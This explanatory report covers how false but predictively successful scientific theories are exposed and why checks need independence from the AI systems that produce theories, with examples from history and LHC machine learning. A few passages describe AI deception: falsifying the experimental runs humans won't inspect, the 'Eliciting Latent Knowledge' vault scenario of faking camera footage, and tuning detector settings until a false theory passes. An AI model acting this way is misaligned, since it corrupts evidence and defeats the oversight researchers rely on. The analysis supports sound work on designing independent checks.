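# Which ways of exposing false scientific theories stay independent of the AI systems that produce the theories

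## What exposes a false theory whose predictions come true?

Scientists test a theory by comparing its predictions with what they observe. A failed prediction counts against the theory, but a successful one is harder to interpret, because false theories can also make successful predictions. Astronomers, for example, used Ptolemy's Earth-centred system to forecast the positions of the planets for some 1,400 years. Scientists exposed such theories by checking them against evidence beyond what the theories already fitted. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose hypotheses about nature, and they also help to design instruments, run experiments and analyse results, so a mistake in an AI system's theory may also affect the check that ought to catch it.

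### Fitting everything seen so far

A theory is empirically adequate if its predictions agree with everything observed so far, whether or not the theory is true. (The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who gave the term its currency in 1980, asked for more: agreement with everything observable, future observations included.)

In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, a physician who mapped deaths from London's 1849 cholera outbreak and found that mortality fell steadily with height above the Thames. Farr thought that noxious air collected in low ground and caused the disease, and the figures fitted his theory. The pattern was real, and anyone could have used it to forecast which districts the next outbreak would hit hardest. But the low districts were also closest to the contaminated river, and its water carried the disease. Farr's records contained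 no data on microorganisms, so Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on them might have forecast deaths even better without getting any closer to the cause.

This problem arises with any finite set of measurements. Suppose a law f(x) exactly matches measurements of a quantity at the points x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Then so does f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ), for any number c, because the added term is zero at each measured point. At every other point, the two laws can differ by any amount, depending on c. Another measurement rules out some rival laws but leaves infinitely many.

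Calculating probabilities doesn't help, because under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, an observation shifts the odds between two theories only if one made it more probable than the other did. For example, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether, an invisible medium for light waves, and supposed that objects shrink as they move through it, while Albert Einstein dropped it. At first their theories explained the known behaviour of light about equally well, so physicists could not decide between them using the experiments of the day.

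Surprising successes give a theory some support, since each one eliminates rivals that failed to predict it, but a false theory can have them too. Newtonian mechanics had a very surprising success in 1846, when it led astronomers to an unknown planet, Neptune, yet it is false for anything that moves fast enough. This example weakens some philosophers' argument that a long run of surprising successes would be a miracle if the theory behind it were false.

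Internal consistency is even weaker evidence that a theory is true, because it rules out only theories that contradict themselves. Lorentz's and Einstein's theories were each consistent, but they disagreed about whether the ether exists, so at most one could be true. Even a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument, shows only that the conclusions follow from the premises, and the premises may be false.

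### Four routes and five links

Scientists have exposed empirically adequate theories by at least four routes.

The first way to expose such a theory is precise measurement. Eighteenth-century chemists held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. In 1774 Antoine Lavoisier heated tin in sealed vessels and weighed everything before and after. The total weight stayed the same until he opened the vessels and air rushed in. The burnt tin was heavier than before, so it had taken something from the air.

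New instruments can also expose a false theory whose predictions have come true. In Ptolemy's system, Venus is always closer to the Earth than the Sun is and roughly in line with the Sun, so it should never look nearly full from Earth. The naked eye cannot make out Venus's shape, but in 1610 Galileo's telescope showed it passing through a full set of phases, like the Moon.

A third way is to test the theory under conditions nobody has tried. Newtonian mechanics works well for cannonballs, but it predicts that an electron with a kinetic energy of half a million electronvolts travels at 1.4 times the speed of light. Physicists had seen signs since the early 1900s that the theory failed for fast electrons. In 1964, William Bertozzi timed electrons at that energy and found that they travelled at about 0.87 times the speed of light.

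The last way to expose such a theory is through disagreement between fields. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the heat leaking out of the ground that the Earth had solidified between 20 and 400 million years ago, and he later favoured the low end. Geologists judged from the thickness of the rocks that the Earth was older than his later estimates. The conflict showed that one side was wrong, but not which. The mistake was Kelvin's, because he had assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction. Radioactive dating now gives an age of about 4.5 billion years.

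None of these verdicts came straight from nature. Between a theory and a verdict on it runs a test chain with five links, and Galileo's case has all of them. The prediction was that Venus would show only a crescent or a dark disc. The choice of test mattered because a crescent seen on a single night would have suited Ptolemy as well as Copernicus; Galileo had to follow the planet for months as it came round from the far side of the Sun. The apparatus was a small telescope that surrounded bright planets with glare and false colour. Data selection meant deciding which parts of such an image belonged to Venus, and which nights were clear enough to count. In the analysis, Galileo reasoned from a small and nearly round disc to a planet whose sunlit face was turned towards the Earth, and which therefore stood beyond the Sun. (This sank Ptolemy without proving Copernicus right. In Tycho Brahe's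 system the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, and Venus shows the same phases.)

A mistake at any one link can save a false theory. Critics suspected that the telescope created what it showed, and Galileo's side could answer by pointing it at distant buildings, whose shape anyone could walk over and check. They also had an advantage nobody needed to mention at the time, which was that Ptolemy's errors could not affect how Galileo's lenses worked.

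### What AI systems contribute

AI systems now work at most of these links. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) sorts them by how much of the work they do, from assistants that search the literature or write code under close direction to integrated systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and use the results to reassess the hypotheses. Integrated systems existed before today's language models. In the 2000s, Adam, a robot that King's group built to study yeast genes, chose experiments to separate competing hypotheses, performed them and updated the probability of each hypothesis.

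Most of the recent excitement, however, concerns systems that mainly produce ideas. Google's Co-Scientist is the best documented. A scientist gives it a research goal in ordinary language. Several copies of the language model Gemini, each with its own job, then draw up hypotheses from the literature, criticise them, compare them in simulated debates and revise the winners. The system ranks the hypotheses by Elo rating, the method chess federations use to rank players from their game results. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, found that across 203 research goals the ratings kept rising as the system used more computing time. These ratings measure how well a hypothesis does in debates judged by a language model, and they include no laboratory results.

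Laboratories have tested a few of the results. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain mobile pieces of DNA, which carry antibiotic-resistance genes, get into so many species of bacteria. The group found that they pick up tails from different viruses, which let them into different hosts. Before publishing, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations with the group's own at the top, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on AI agents in science.

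The system had a good deal of help, because its source material included a 2023 paper by the same group that described these elements taking virus tails. At the time, the group believed that the elements used only tails from viruses infecting the same cell. The system's hypothesis was therefore less imaginative than it sounds. But the experiments were an unusually clean test of it, because the group had done them before anyone asked the AI, so the system could not have influenced them.

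In the other well-known case, the experiments came after the AI's proposals. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, grew tiny liver-like organoids from human stem cells and used a signalling protein to cause scarring in them. A fluorescent label marked the cells that make collagen, the material of scars, and a second stain showed whether a drug was killing cells. Co-Scientist had proposed three targets among the proteins that control which genes are active. Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the work, had picked two others from the literature. Drugs against both of Peltz's targets failed, as did the drug against one of the AI's targets, which was also toxic. Drugs against the AI's other two targets worked. Three different drugs against a protein called BRD4 blocked the scarring, and so did vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that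 inhibits enzymes called histone deacetylases. Vorinostat also reduced by 91% the changes in DNA packing that the scarring signal causes.

Two of the AI's three targets succeeded and neither of the professor's two did, but this is weak evidence that the AI chooses better. If the two successes had fallen at random among the five targets, both would have been among the AI's three in 3 cases out of 10. The evidence that the drugs work in organoids is much stronger, because Guan and colleagues saw the effect in the fluorescence, in counts of sorted cells and in stained tissue. Whether the drugs work in patients is still unknown. Co-Scientist also suggested follow-up experiments, including single-cell RNA sequencing, so its role in this study already extended beyond the theory to the choice of tests.

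The leukaemia results of Gottweis and colleagues are more mixed. The team asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against the disease and tested three. One of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar, while a non-cancerous control line needed 180. The paper highlights this 18-fold margin, but two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, several times the dose that harmed the control cells.

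### Ideas outrun the tests

Each batch of organoids took about three weeks to grow and treat. Co-Scientist produced its five explanations of antibiotic resistance in two days. Google DeepMind builds its essay on this mismatch, arguing that agents have made conjectures easy to produce while refutations are still slow because they happen in laboratories and institutions. In materials science, the top-scoring candidates from its search agent AlphaEvolve are only leads until someone makes the catalyst and measures it. Robots can speed up testing only to a limited extent, because cells still take time to grow. Google DeepMind sells tools for generating conjectures, which makes its admission more believable. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about biomedicine in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. Laboratories have confirmed several AI findings, but the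 full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". This backlog makes it tempting to hand the testing to AI as well.

Most AI output in the natural sciences consists of candidate materials, fitted models and hypotheses about particular mechanisms. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures in 2023, and Djajadikerta points out that the great majority were substitutions within known types, such as one element swapped for its neighbour in the periodic table. Another model, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, predicted orbits accurately but had no theory to explain them. It contained a patchwork of regularities and no representation of gravity.

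The most ambitious theory so far with a large AI contribution is probably a quantum theory of gravity from November 2026. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a way to turn Einstein's theory for empty space into a quantum theory. Chandrasekaran, the sole author, is a Stanford physicist who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, according to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra helped with several of the calculations and proofs, but calling the theory "AI-proposed" would overstate the model's role. The project used about 400 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and OpenAI supplied the computing power, according to *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (IO+, 2026).

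One of the paper's calculations gives a finite answer where the usual method of approximation gives infinity. The theory also yields the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, matches a correction to it that the physicist Ashoke Sen had obtained by other means, and reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies. These checks all test consistency, either within the theory or with earlier theory. Even the entropy formula is a theoretical result, since nobody has ever measured the entropy of a black hole. Oppenheim (2026) challenges the paper on theoretical grounds too, writing in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that it does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity, because it sidesteps, assumes away or leaves out the problems that stalled this approach in the 1980s.

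### One system at every link

If an AI system one day produces a theory of this reach that fits everything known, the same system may well work out what the theory predicts. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost below $3 each, and several of its apparent failures turned out to be errors in the human answers. Physicists would be foolish not to use such a tool. AI can also help with the apparatus, as the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* describes.

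An AI system may also interpret the results, and this has already caused problems. A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in which software chose, ran and interpreted robotic experiments, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but other scientists later disputed its identification of what it had made. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) discusses that case and ChemCrow, a chemistry system whose developers found that the language model GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones. One system may thus supply the theory, the prediction, the instrument and the analysis, which would remove the advantage Galileo had over Ptolemy.

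Two different things can go wrong in that situation. One is honest shared error, in which a single mistake or bias affects both the theory and the check on it. Any system that learned from Farr's cholera records and then tested what it had learned against the same records would have made this kind of error. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist faces a similar risk, because it draws on published papers, some of them wrong, and rarely sees unpublished negative results. The other is deception, in which a system has grounds to think a theory is false but interferes with the test to get it accepted.

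King takes comfort in the fact that the physical world does not set out to mislead anyone. But scientists now study that world through a good deal of software, and King's own list of dangers includes AI that would "automate error".

The distinction between honest error and deception matters in practice because a deceptive system can put false results where people won't look. If faulty software distorts all of an experiment's 100 runs, a careful human check of any ten will find the fault. But a deceptive system that can tell which ten runs people will check can leave those alone and falsify the other ninety. A check that doesn't repeat the mistake is therefore enough to catch an honest error, but to catch deception it must also be one the system can't influence or predict.

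## What makes a check independent of the system it checks?

A check on a theory is independent if the error that produced the theory doesn't also make the theory more likely to pass. Who runs the check, and where, matters only if it changes the mistakes the check is prone to. Technicians shaped the main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope using an optical testing device in which one lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place. They then certified the mirror with the same device, so the error that misshaped the mirror also let it pass. Two cruder devices had indicated a flaw, but the staff trusted the more precise one, and in 1990 the telescope went into orbit and sent back blurred pictures.

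For two checks, A and B, on a theory T, independence means that

P(A and B both pass T | T is false) = P(A passes T | T is false) × P(B passes T | T is false),

where the upright bar stands for "given that". If each check passes one false theory in ten, both together will pass one in a hundred. The condition "T is false" is essential. Good checks all pass a true theory, so agreement alone is no sign of a shared error. The danger is that checks will agree about a theory that is wrong.

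### Different instruments, same mistake

Under an electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dark dots, which might be part of the cell or a product of the microscope. *Microscopes*, a chapter in Hacking's 1983 book on experiment, describes how the biologist Richard Skaer found out which. Skaer mounted slices of platelet on a metal grid with a letter in each square, photographed them with the electron microscope, then stained them and looked again under a fluorescence microscope. The dots were in the same places in the same squares. Skaer had expected to prove that they were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes of seeing the pictures. Hacking calls the physical processes behind the two microscopes "essentially unrelated chunks of physics" and thinks it absurd to suppose that both would produce the same false pattern by chance.

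The argument works for errors that arise inside the microscopes. But both microscopes imaged the same slices, so any damage from the slicing would have appeared in both sets of pictures.

Biologists made a mistake of this kind with bacteria. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) describe the mesosome, a structure that Philip Fitz-James reported around 1960. Fitz-James saw it with electron and light microscopes, after fixing the cells in several ways, and also reported it in living bacteria. Other researchers purified mesosomes and spent years looking for their function. Most biologists now think the structure was an artefact of how all these researchers prepared their samples.

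However, a shared weak point doesn't make a conclusion false. In 1944 Oswald Avery's group used six kinds of analysis to argue, correctly, that genes are made of DNA. Critics fairly objected that all six relied on one method of purifying the material, which could have left up to 5% protein undetected.

Checks done in separate laboratories and companies are not necessarily independent either. Hundreds of studies, by university groups and drug companies in many countries, used the cell line MDA-MB-435 to study breast cancer. In the 2000s, genetic tests matched it to a line from a melanoma, a skin cancer. The laboratories had different staff and equipment, but they were all growing descendants of the same mislabelled cells.

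People who disagree can still share an error. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) calls a result robust if several independent methods lead to it, and warns that robustness is an illusion if the methods only look independent. His main example is group selection, the idea that evolution selects among groups of organisms as well as among individuals. Both sympathetic and sceptical biologists built mathematical models of it, and nearly all the models predicted that it would rarely matter in nature. Michael Wade then bred flour beetles and found that group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

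Wade reexamined twelve of the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which counted against group selection. Every model made at least three of them. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction have the larger effect. Wimsatt traces these assumptions to a shared habit of treating a group as a mere collection of individuals.

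AI systems may share more habits than human researchers do. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss plans to let AI agents do AI safety research. They expect the agents' findings to be more correlated than those of human researchers, because agents may have the same training data, training process and even weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

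Two experiments in one laboratory, on the other hand, can be independent enough for one to expose the other's error. In 2011 the OPERA experiment, under Italy's Gran Sasso mountain, timed neutrinos arriving from the CERN laboratory near Geneva and found them travelling slightly faster than light. ICARUS, in the same underground laboratory, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found nothing unusual. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, describes the two experiments as partly independent. A fault in the beam could have distorted both results, but the fault was in OPERA's own equipment, and ICARUS had a different detector.

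### What has to differ

Philosophers disagree about what has to differ between one check and another, or between a check and the theory. Kosso (1998), in the encyclopedia article *Observation*, argues that the difference must be in the theories involved. Every observation may rely on some theory, but it needn't rely on the theory under test. For example, a mercury thermometer with an evenly spaced scale can't show whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, because the scale is based on the assumption that it does. Galileo's telescope relied on optics, which didn't depend on whether Venus circles the Sun.

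The sociologist Harry Collins identified a circularity in experiments. Scientists judge whether a new technique works by whether it gives the correct result, but they may need a working technique to find out what the correct result is. Culp (1995), in *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, replied that scientists can break this circle by using several techniques, but these "must not all use the same theoretical presuppositions" to interpret the raw data.

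Hacking puts less weight on theory. Most biologists don't know enough optics to satisfy a physicist, but they learn through practice to tell real structures from artefacts. Users of the field emission microscope kept trusting its pictures of molecules even after physicists changed their explanation of how the microscope formed them.

The lettered grids provide a more direct reason for trust. Their makers draw each grid large, in pen and ink, then shrink it photographically, and many kinds of microscope show the letters they drew. This is calibration, which means finding out how an instrument responds to known inputs. Hacking uses the grids to argue against van Fraassen, who denies that people see through microscopes. Van Fraassen argues that astronauts could fly to Jupiter and look at its moons directly, but nobody can shrink to the size of a cell. Hacking replies that people can shrink the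 grid instead.

Calibration adds no evidence about a theory, but it can make existing evidence more secure. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from its security, which is how well the evidence holds up if an assumption behind the test turns out to be wrong. For example, pointing a telescope at a distant building makes the telescope's evidence about Venus more secure, even though it reveals nothing new about Venus.

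Stegenga and Menon argue that differences in theory, material or technique are not enough to make pieces of evidence independent. They imagine a detective with a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla, California. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond, compared with 40% of the others, and the figures for type A blood are the same. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. The clues can't simply be added up, even though the laboratory methods for hair and blood have nothing important in common.

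The example is contrived, as Stegenga and Menon admit, but it shows why they define independence in terms of probabilities. The probability of getting both pieces of evidence must equal the product of their separate probabilities, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. They concede that experimenters often can't tell whether this condition holds. They also allow checks to share an assumption that nobody has good reason to doubt, so two microscopes that both depend on the wave theory of light can still count as independent.

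Honest, accurate tests can also support a false theory. Schupbach, another philosopher of science, points out that a rival hypothesis may predict the same results. Suppose two teams with nothing in common had each compared cholera deaths with height above the Thames. Both would have found Farr's pattern, and the noxious-air theory would have passed twice. But both passes would have come from the same confusion of height with water supply that produced the theory, so neither check would have been independent.

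Schupbach suggests asking which rival explanations a new test could rule out. By that standard, another map of cholera deaths by elevation was of little use, and John Snow's study of the 1854 epidemic was much more useful because it compared households on the same streets that bought water from different companies.

### Repeating a test that may be biased

Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that two readings from different instruments aren't always better than two from the same one. In their model, an instrument is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and gives a positive report at random with a fixed probability.

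In a simple version, an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, an unreliable one gives a positive report 10% of the time, and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. After one positive report from each of two instruments, the probability that the hypothesis is false is 7.5%. After two positive reports from a single instrument, it is only 3.7%. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports only 1% of the time, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument works.

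Claveau objects that unreliable instruments in science are usually biased rather than random, and a biased instrument repeats its mistakes. With the same starting numbers, the hypothesis has a 22% probability of being false after one positive report from an instrument that may be biased. A second positive report from the same instrument doesn't change that probability, but one from a separate instrument lowers it to 7.5%. Claveau compares using the same instrument again to running the same calculation twice on the same data. More independence can still be worse in his model, but only if each source starts with less than an 18% chance of being reliable.

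AI systems make both random and systematic errors. A language model's output is usually partly random, so asking it the same question ten times will expose some of its random errors, but not a mistake that it learned in training and makes every time.

Bovens and Hartmann also consider a hypothesis that tends to be true or false together with the theory of the instrument that tests it. In their model, this connection can weaken the support for a hypothesis that was already likely but strengthen the support for an unlikely one. If a faulty instrument always gives a positive report, however, an instrument with independent backing is better no matter how unlikely the hypothesis is. An AI system that produced both a theory and the software for testing it could create this situation, because one mistake could both make the theory false and make the software favour it.

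### What one outside test is worth

Wimsatt borrowed a formula from reliability engineering to explain why independent evidence is powerful. If each of m independent methods fails with probability p, all of them fail with probability pᵐ, which shrinks rapidly as m grows. If the methods share an error, adding more of them doesn't reduce the probability that they all fail.

Suppose that a test always passes a true theory and passes a false one with probability 0.1. Suppose also that, when the theory is false, there is a probability of 0.2 that a shared error makes every AI-run test pass it. Two AI-run tests then both pass a false theory with probability

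0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.208.

With ten AI-run tests, the second term is almost zero, but the total is still 0.2. An outside test, which the shared error doesn't affect, divides either figure by ten.

Let q be the probability that a false theory would pass every test. If the theory had an even chance of being true beforehand and passes them all, Bayes' rule gives a probability of q/(1 + q) that it is false.

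| Tests passed | Chance that a false theory passes them all | Probability that the theory is false |
|---|---|---|
| Two fully independent tests | 0.01 | 1% |
| Two AI-run tests | 0.208 | 17% |
| Ten AI-run tests | 0.200 | 17% |
| Two AI-run tests and one outside test | 0.0208 | 2% |
| Two AI-run tests and one crude outside test | 0.104 | 9% |

The crude test in the last row passes half of all false theories, but adding it still lowers the probability more than adding any number of AI-run tests, which can never bring the probability below about 17%.

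Engineers have used this kind of calculation since the 1970s, when Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model for nuclear power plants. A plant may have two emergency pumps in case one fails. Some faults stop a single pump, while others, such as a flood or a design flaw, stop both. In the model, β is the fraction of a pump's failures that come from shared causes. If each pump fails with probability Q, both fail with probability roughly βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

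In the example, a "failure" means passing a false theory. A single AI-run test fails with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the shared error accounts for 0.2 of that, so β is about 0.71. The approximate formula then gives 0.206, close to the exact 0.208. Engineers often assume a β of around 0.1 or less for hardware. Nobody knows the right value for AI-run tests of scientific theories, but experiments have found that different AI models, like separately written programs, make the same mistakes more often than expected by chance.

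The 0.2 figure is invented, and it may be too low for a theory that came from the same AI system. If such a theory is false, the system has probably already made a mistake about the subject, and it may well repeat that mistake in the tests.

The calculation also assumes that the shared error cannot affect the outside test. The error could affect it if, say, the outside laboratory used reference data that the AI had prepared. If the chance of the error affecting that test were one in four, a false theory would pass all three tests with probability 0.066 instead of 0.0208, and the final probability that the theory is false would be 6% instead of 2%.

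In practice, true theories sometimes fail tests, so adding a crude test increases the risk of rejecting a true theory. When a theory fails a test, researchers should look for the fault, which may be in the test.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are bad at judging how far the uncertainties in different findings are connected, and that misjudging this can make an overall verdict badly wrong even if no single finding is.

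### Sensors that an AI system can influence

The calculation assumes that a shared error is an accident. A different problem arises if an AI system can affect the instrument people use to judge its work. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe. The report is about "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to report what it knows.

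The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a vault with a diamond in it, a camera, and machinery to keep thieves out. An AI system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the vault runs the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences stop the thief, while in others the diamond disappears but something in front of the camera shows a picture of it. The footage can look the same in both cases, so people who choose by the footage can't tell which sequences protect the diamond. If faking the picture is easier or more reliable than stopping the thief, a thorough search for good footage will tend to find the fake.

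This happens whenever people select the AI system's plans by what a sensor shows and some of those plans affect the sensor, even if the system has no intention of deceiving anyone.

If people train the system to say whether the diamond is still there, using cases where they already know the answer, it could learn either to report its own information about the diamond or to predict what a person watching the footage would believe. Both methods give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly. They differ only when the footage is misleading, which is when people need the answer. Calibration has the same weakness when an AI system controls the instrument, because the system might recognise a test object and treat it differently from a cell. Hacking could trust the lettered grids because a microscope can't do this.

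In a laboratory, the equivalent of the fake picture could be a filter or a threshold. Suppose an AI system tries 20 detector settings and keeps the one that most clearly shows the effect a theory predicts. If the theory is false and each setting has an independent 10% chance of showing the effect anyway, the chance that at least one will show it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so a test meant to pass 10% of false theories would pass 88% of them.

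More sensors help only if the system can't influence them too. Measurements made before the system was involved, like those of Penadés's group, avoid this problem.

### Rating each link

To compare the four routes, this report rates how much each link of a test chain relies on AI, using a three-step scale of its own. A link is "AI absent" if no AI system's output could change the verdict at that point. It is "AI replaceable" if an AI system does the work but people could do it by other means, with some loss of time, money or precision. It is "AI essential" if nobody can currently do the work without AI.

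| Link | AI replaceable at a cost if | AI essential if |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | people can derive it by hand or with ordinary software | nobody can get from the theory to a testable number without AI |
| Choice of test | people can find a test that separates the theory from its rivals, even if it is not the best one | only AI can find such a test |
| Apparatus | people can build and run a version without AI, even if it is less precise | the instrument doesn't work without AI control |
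| Data selection | the raw data survive and people can apply a fixed rule to them | an AI system discards data that nobody can store or recover |
| Analysis | people can repeat it with simpler methods, at least on a sample | no simpler method can find the signal |

AI here means a system that learned its behaviour from data. Ordinary software doesn't count, unless an AI system wrote it and nobody has checked it. A language model that books telescope time doesn't count either, as long as its choice of nights can't affect the result.

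The ratings measure reliance on AI, not accuracy. People working without AI can still make a link unreliable, as the staff who certified Hubble's mirror did. It also makes no sense to average the ratings along a chain, because an error at one link can be enough to pass a false theory.

A rating of "replaceable" means only that an independent check is possible, and someone still has to carry it out. The analysis at A-Lab was replaceable because its X-ray data were available. The dispute over its compounds began when chemists examined the data themselves.

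## How much of an experiment already passes through AI?

Particle physicists have handed more of their experiments to AI than most scientists have. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) describes how all four main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's proton collider, use or are developing machine learning to simulate collisions, choose which ones to record and identify the particles they produce. Most of these systems are small neural networks that each do a single job. They have little in common with the language models that propose hypotheses, so they are unlikely to repeat a language model's mistakes. But many of them were trained on simulated collisions, and an error in the simulation can affect all of those.

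### Four stages and a simulator

*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) divides an experiment in fundamental physics into four stages. Data collection includes designing the detector and setting the rules for what it records, so it covers the choice of test, the apparatus and much of the data selection. Physicists have only begun to let AI design detectors. Summarisation turns raw signals into quantities such as a particle's energy and direction. Statistical modelling works out how often each value of those quantities should occur if a theory is true, and statistical inference compares that expectation with the data. The last three stages belong mostly to the analysis link.

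The damage a mistake does depends on the stage. If a mistake stops physicists from collecting information, they can't recover it later. At the summarisation stage, a network that performs poorly usually just slows them down. If it recognises 60% of the particle jets it is meant to identify instead of 80%, the experiment needs more data, but the conclusion is still sound as long as physicists know the figure is 60%. If they took the figure from a simulation that differs from the real detector, the conclusion may be wrong.

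Physicists rely on simulation because nobody can calculate directly what a detector should record if a theory is true. A theory may describe two colliding quarks, but the detector records electrical signals. Between the collision and the signals, showers of new particles form, decay and hit layers of metal, all partly at random. So physicists simulate one collision after another and count the outcomes. Geant4, the standard program for following particles through a detector, takes 1 to 10 seconds per collision, and a full analysis may need 1 to 10 billion collisions. A single processor would take about 32 to 3,200 years to simulate that many.

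Physicists speed up simulation by training a neural network on Geant4's output until it can produce similar output directly, without following any particles. Grosso and colleagues say these learned simulators are 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. ALICE, the LHC experiment for collisions of heavy nuclei, is testing a network that simulates a small detector far down the beam line about a million times faster than the full method. It already routinely uses another network for electrons that spiral inside its main tracking chamber, which is ten times faster.

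A learned simulator can look right overall and still get rare outcomes wrong, and physicists often look for new particles among the rare outcomes. Suppose a simulator predicts that known physics will produce 100 collisions above some energy, when the true average is 130. Physicists count 130 and see a surplus of 30, even though known physics accounts for all of them. Chance variation in a count of 100 is about √100 = 10, so the surplus is three standard deviations. Collecting more data makes the false discovery more convincing. With ten times as much, they expect 1,000 and count 1,300, and the surplus grows to 300/√1000, or about 9.5 standard deviations, when particle physicists usually claim a discovery at five. The simulator could just as easily err in the other direction and predict 160, which would hide a real signal of 30.

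An AI system that proposed a new particle to explain the surplus would find support for it in every analysis that used the same simulator. Repeating the analysis would help as little as adding more AI-run tests did in the earlier calculation.

Physicists guard against this by calibrating the simulator against real collisions in a control region, where they expect only known physics. If the simulator predicts 100 collisions there and the detector records 130, they can scale its predictions up. Grosso and colleagues insist that the simulator must not have been trained on these collisions, and that physicists must carry any remaining uncertainty through to the final result.

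Calibration still misses some errors. Physicists often correct for fewer quantities than the network uses, so an error in how two quantities vary together can remain. If the network never produces some rare kind of collision, there are no examples of it to scale up. Another network trained on the biased simulator's output may amplify the bias.

A learned simulator still counts as replaceable AI, because physicists can run Geant4 on a smaller sample and compare the results. The comparison would catch errors that the network added, but not errors in Geant4 itself, which the network also learned.

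### Choosing among 40 million collisions a second

CMS, one of the LHC's two general-purpose detectors, has to choose among about 40 million collisions a second, far more than anyone could store. Its level-1 trigger, a system of programmable chips, permanently discards all but about 100,000 of them and has 3.8 microseconds for each decision, as Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli (2025) explain in *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*.

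Physicists wrote most of the trigger's rules, which select collisions with features such as a very energetic muon. These rules can miss events that nobody has thought to look for, so CMS also runs two neural networks in the trigger, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to look for collisions that are unusual in any way.

CICADA and AXOL1TL are both based on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it from them. The autoencoder trains on collisions that CMS recorded at random, nearly all of which are ordinary, so it rebuilds ordinary collisions more accurately than strange ones. CICADA's input is the energy in each of 252 blocks of the calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures energy. Its anomaly score is based on the average squared difference between the measured and rebuilt energies. CICADA's autoencoder has about 300,000 adjustable numbers, too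 many for the trigger's chips, so CMS trained a smaller network, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, to predict the score directly from the measured energies. AXOL1TL runs later, on muons, jets and energy totals that the trigger has already reconstructed.

The two networks selected more than four billion collisions in 2024, according to *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026). The other triggers would have kept many of these anyway. Collisions that only the networks selected made up less than 1% of the level-1 trigger's output. ATLAS, the LHC's other general-purpose detector, has a similar trigger, but so far it passes only about one collision a second at the first level.

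Physicists check the networks' selections by looking for particles they already know. Nobody gave AXOL1TL information about specific particles, but when CMS plotted the combined mass of muon pairs in the collisions AXOL1TL had selected, the peaks of two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, stood out clearly. The Z, which is rarer and more energetic, stood out more than it does in ordinary data. In a related test on stored data, CMS trained a classifier without labelling which collisions contained top quarks. The classifier still found those collisions, and physicists could identify the top quark's mass, its three-pronged decay and the bottom quark among its products from the jets the classifier had selected.

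These tests cover only what the networks kept. An unknown particle could produce collisions that an autoencoder rebuilds easily, leaving no trace in the selected data. The randomly recorded collisions show some of what the trigger throws away, but they are unlikely to include anything rare, because a process that happens once in a billion collisions will turn up only about once in every billion recorded at random.

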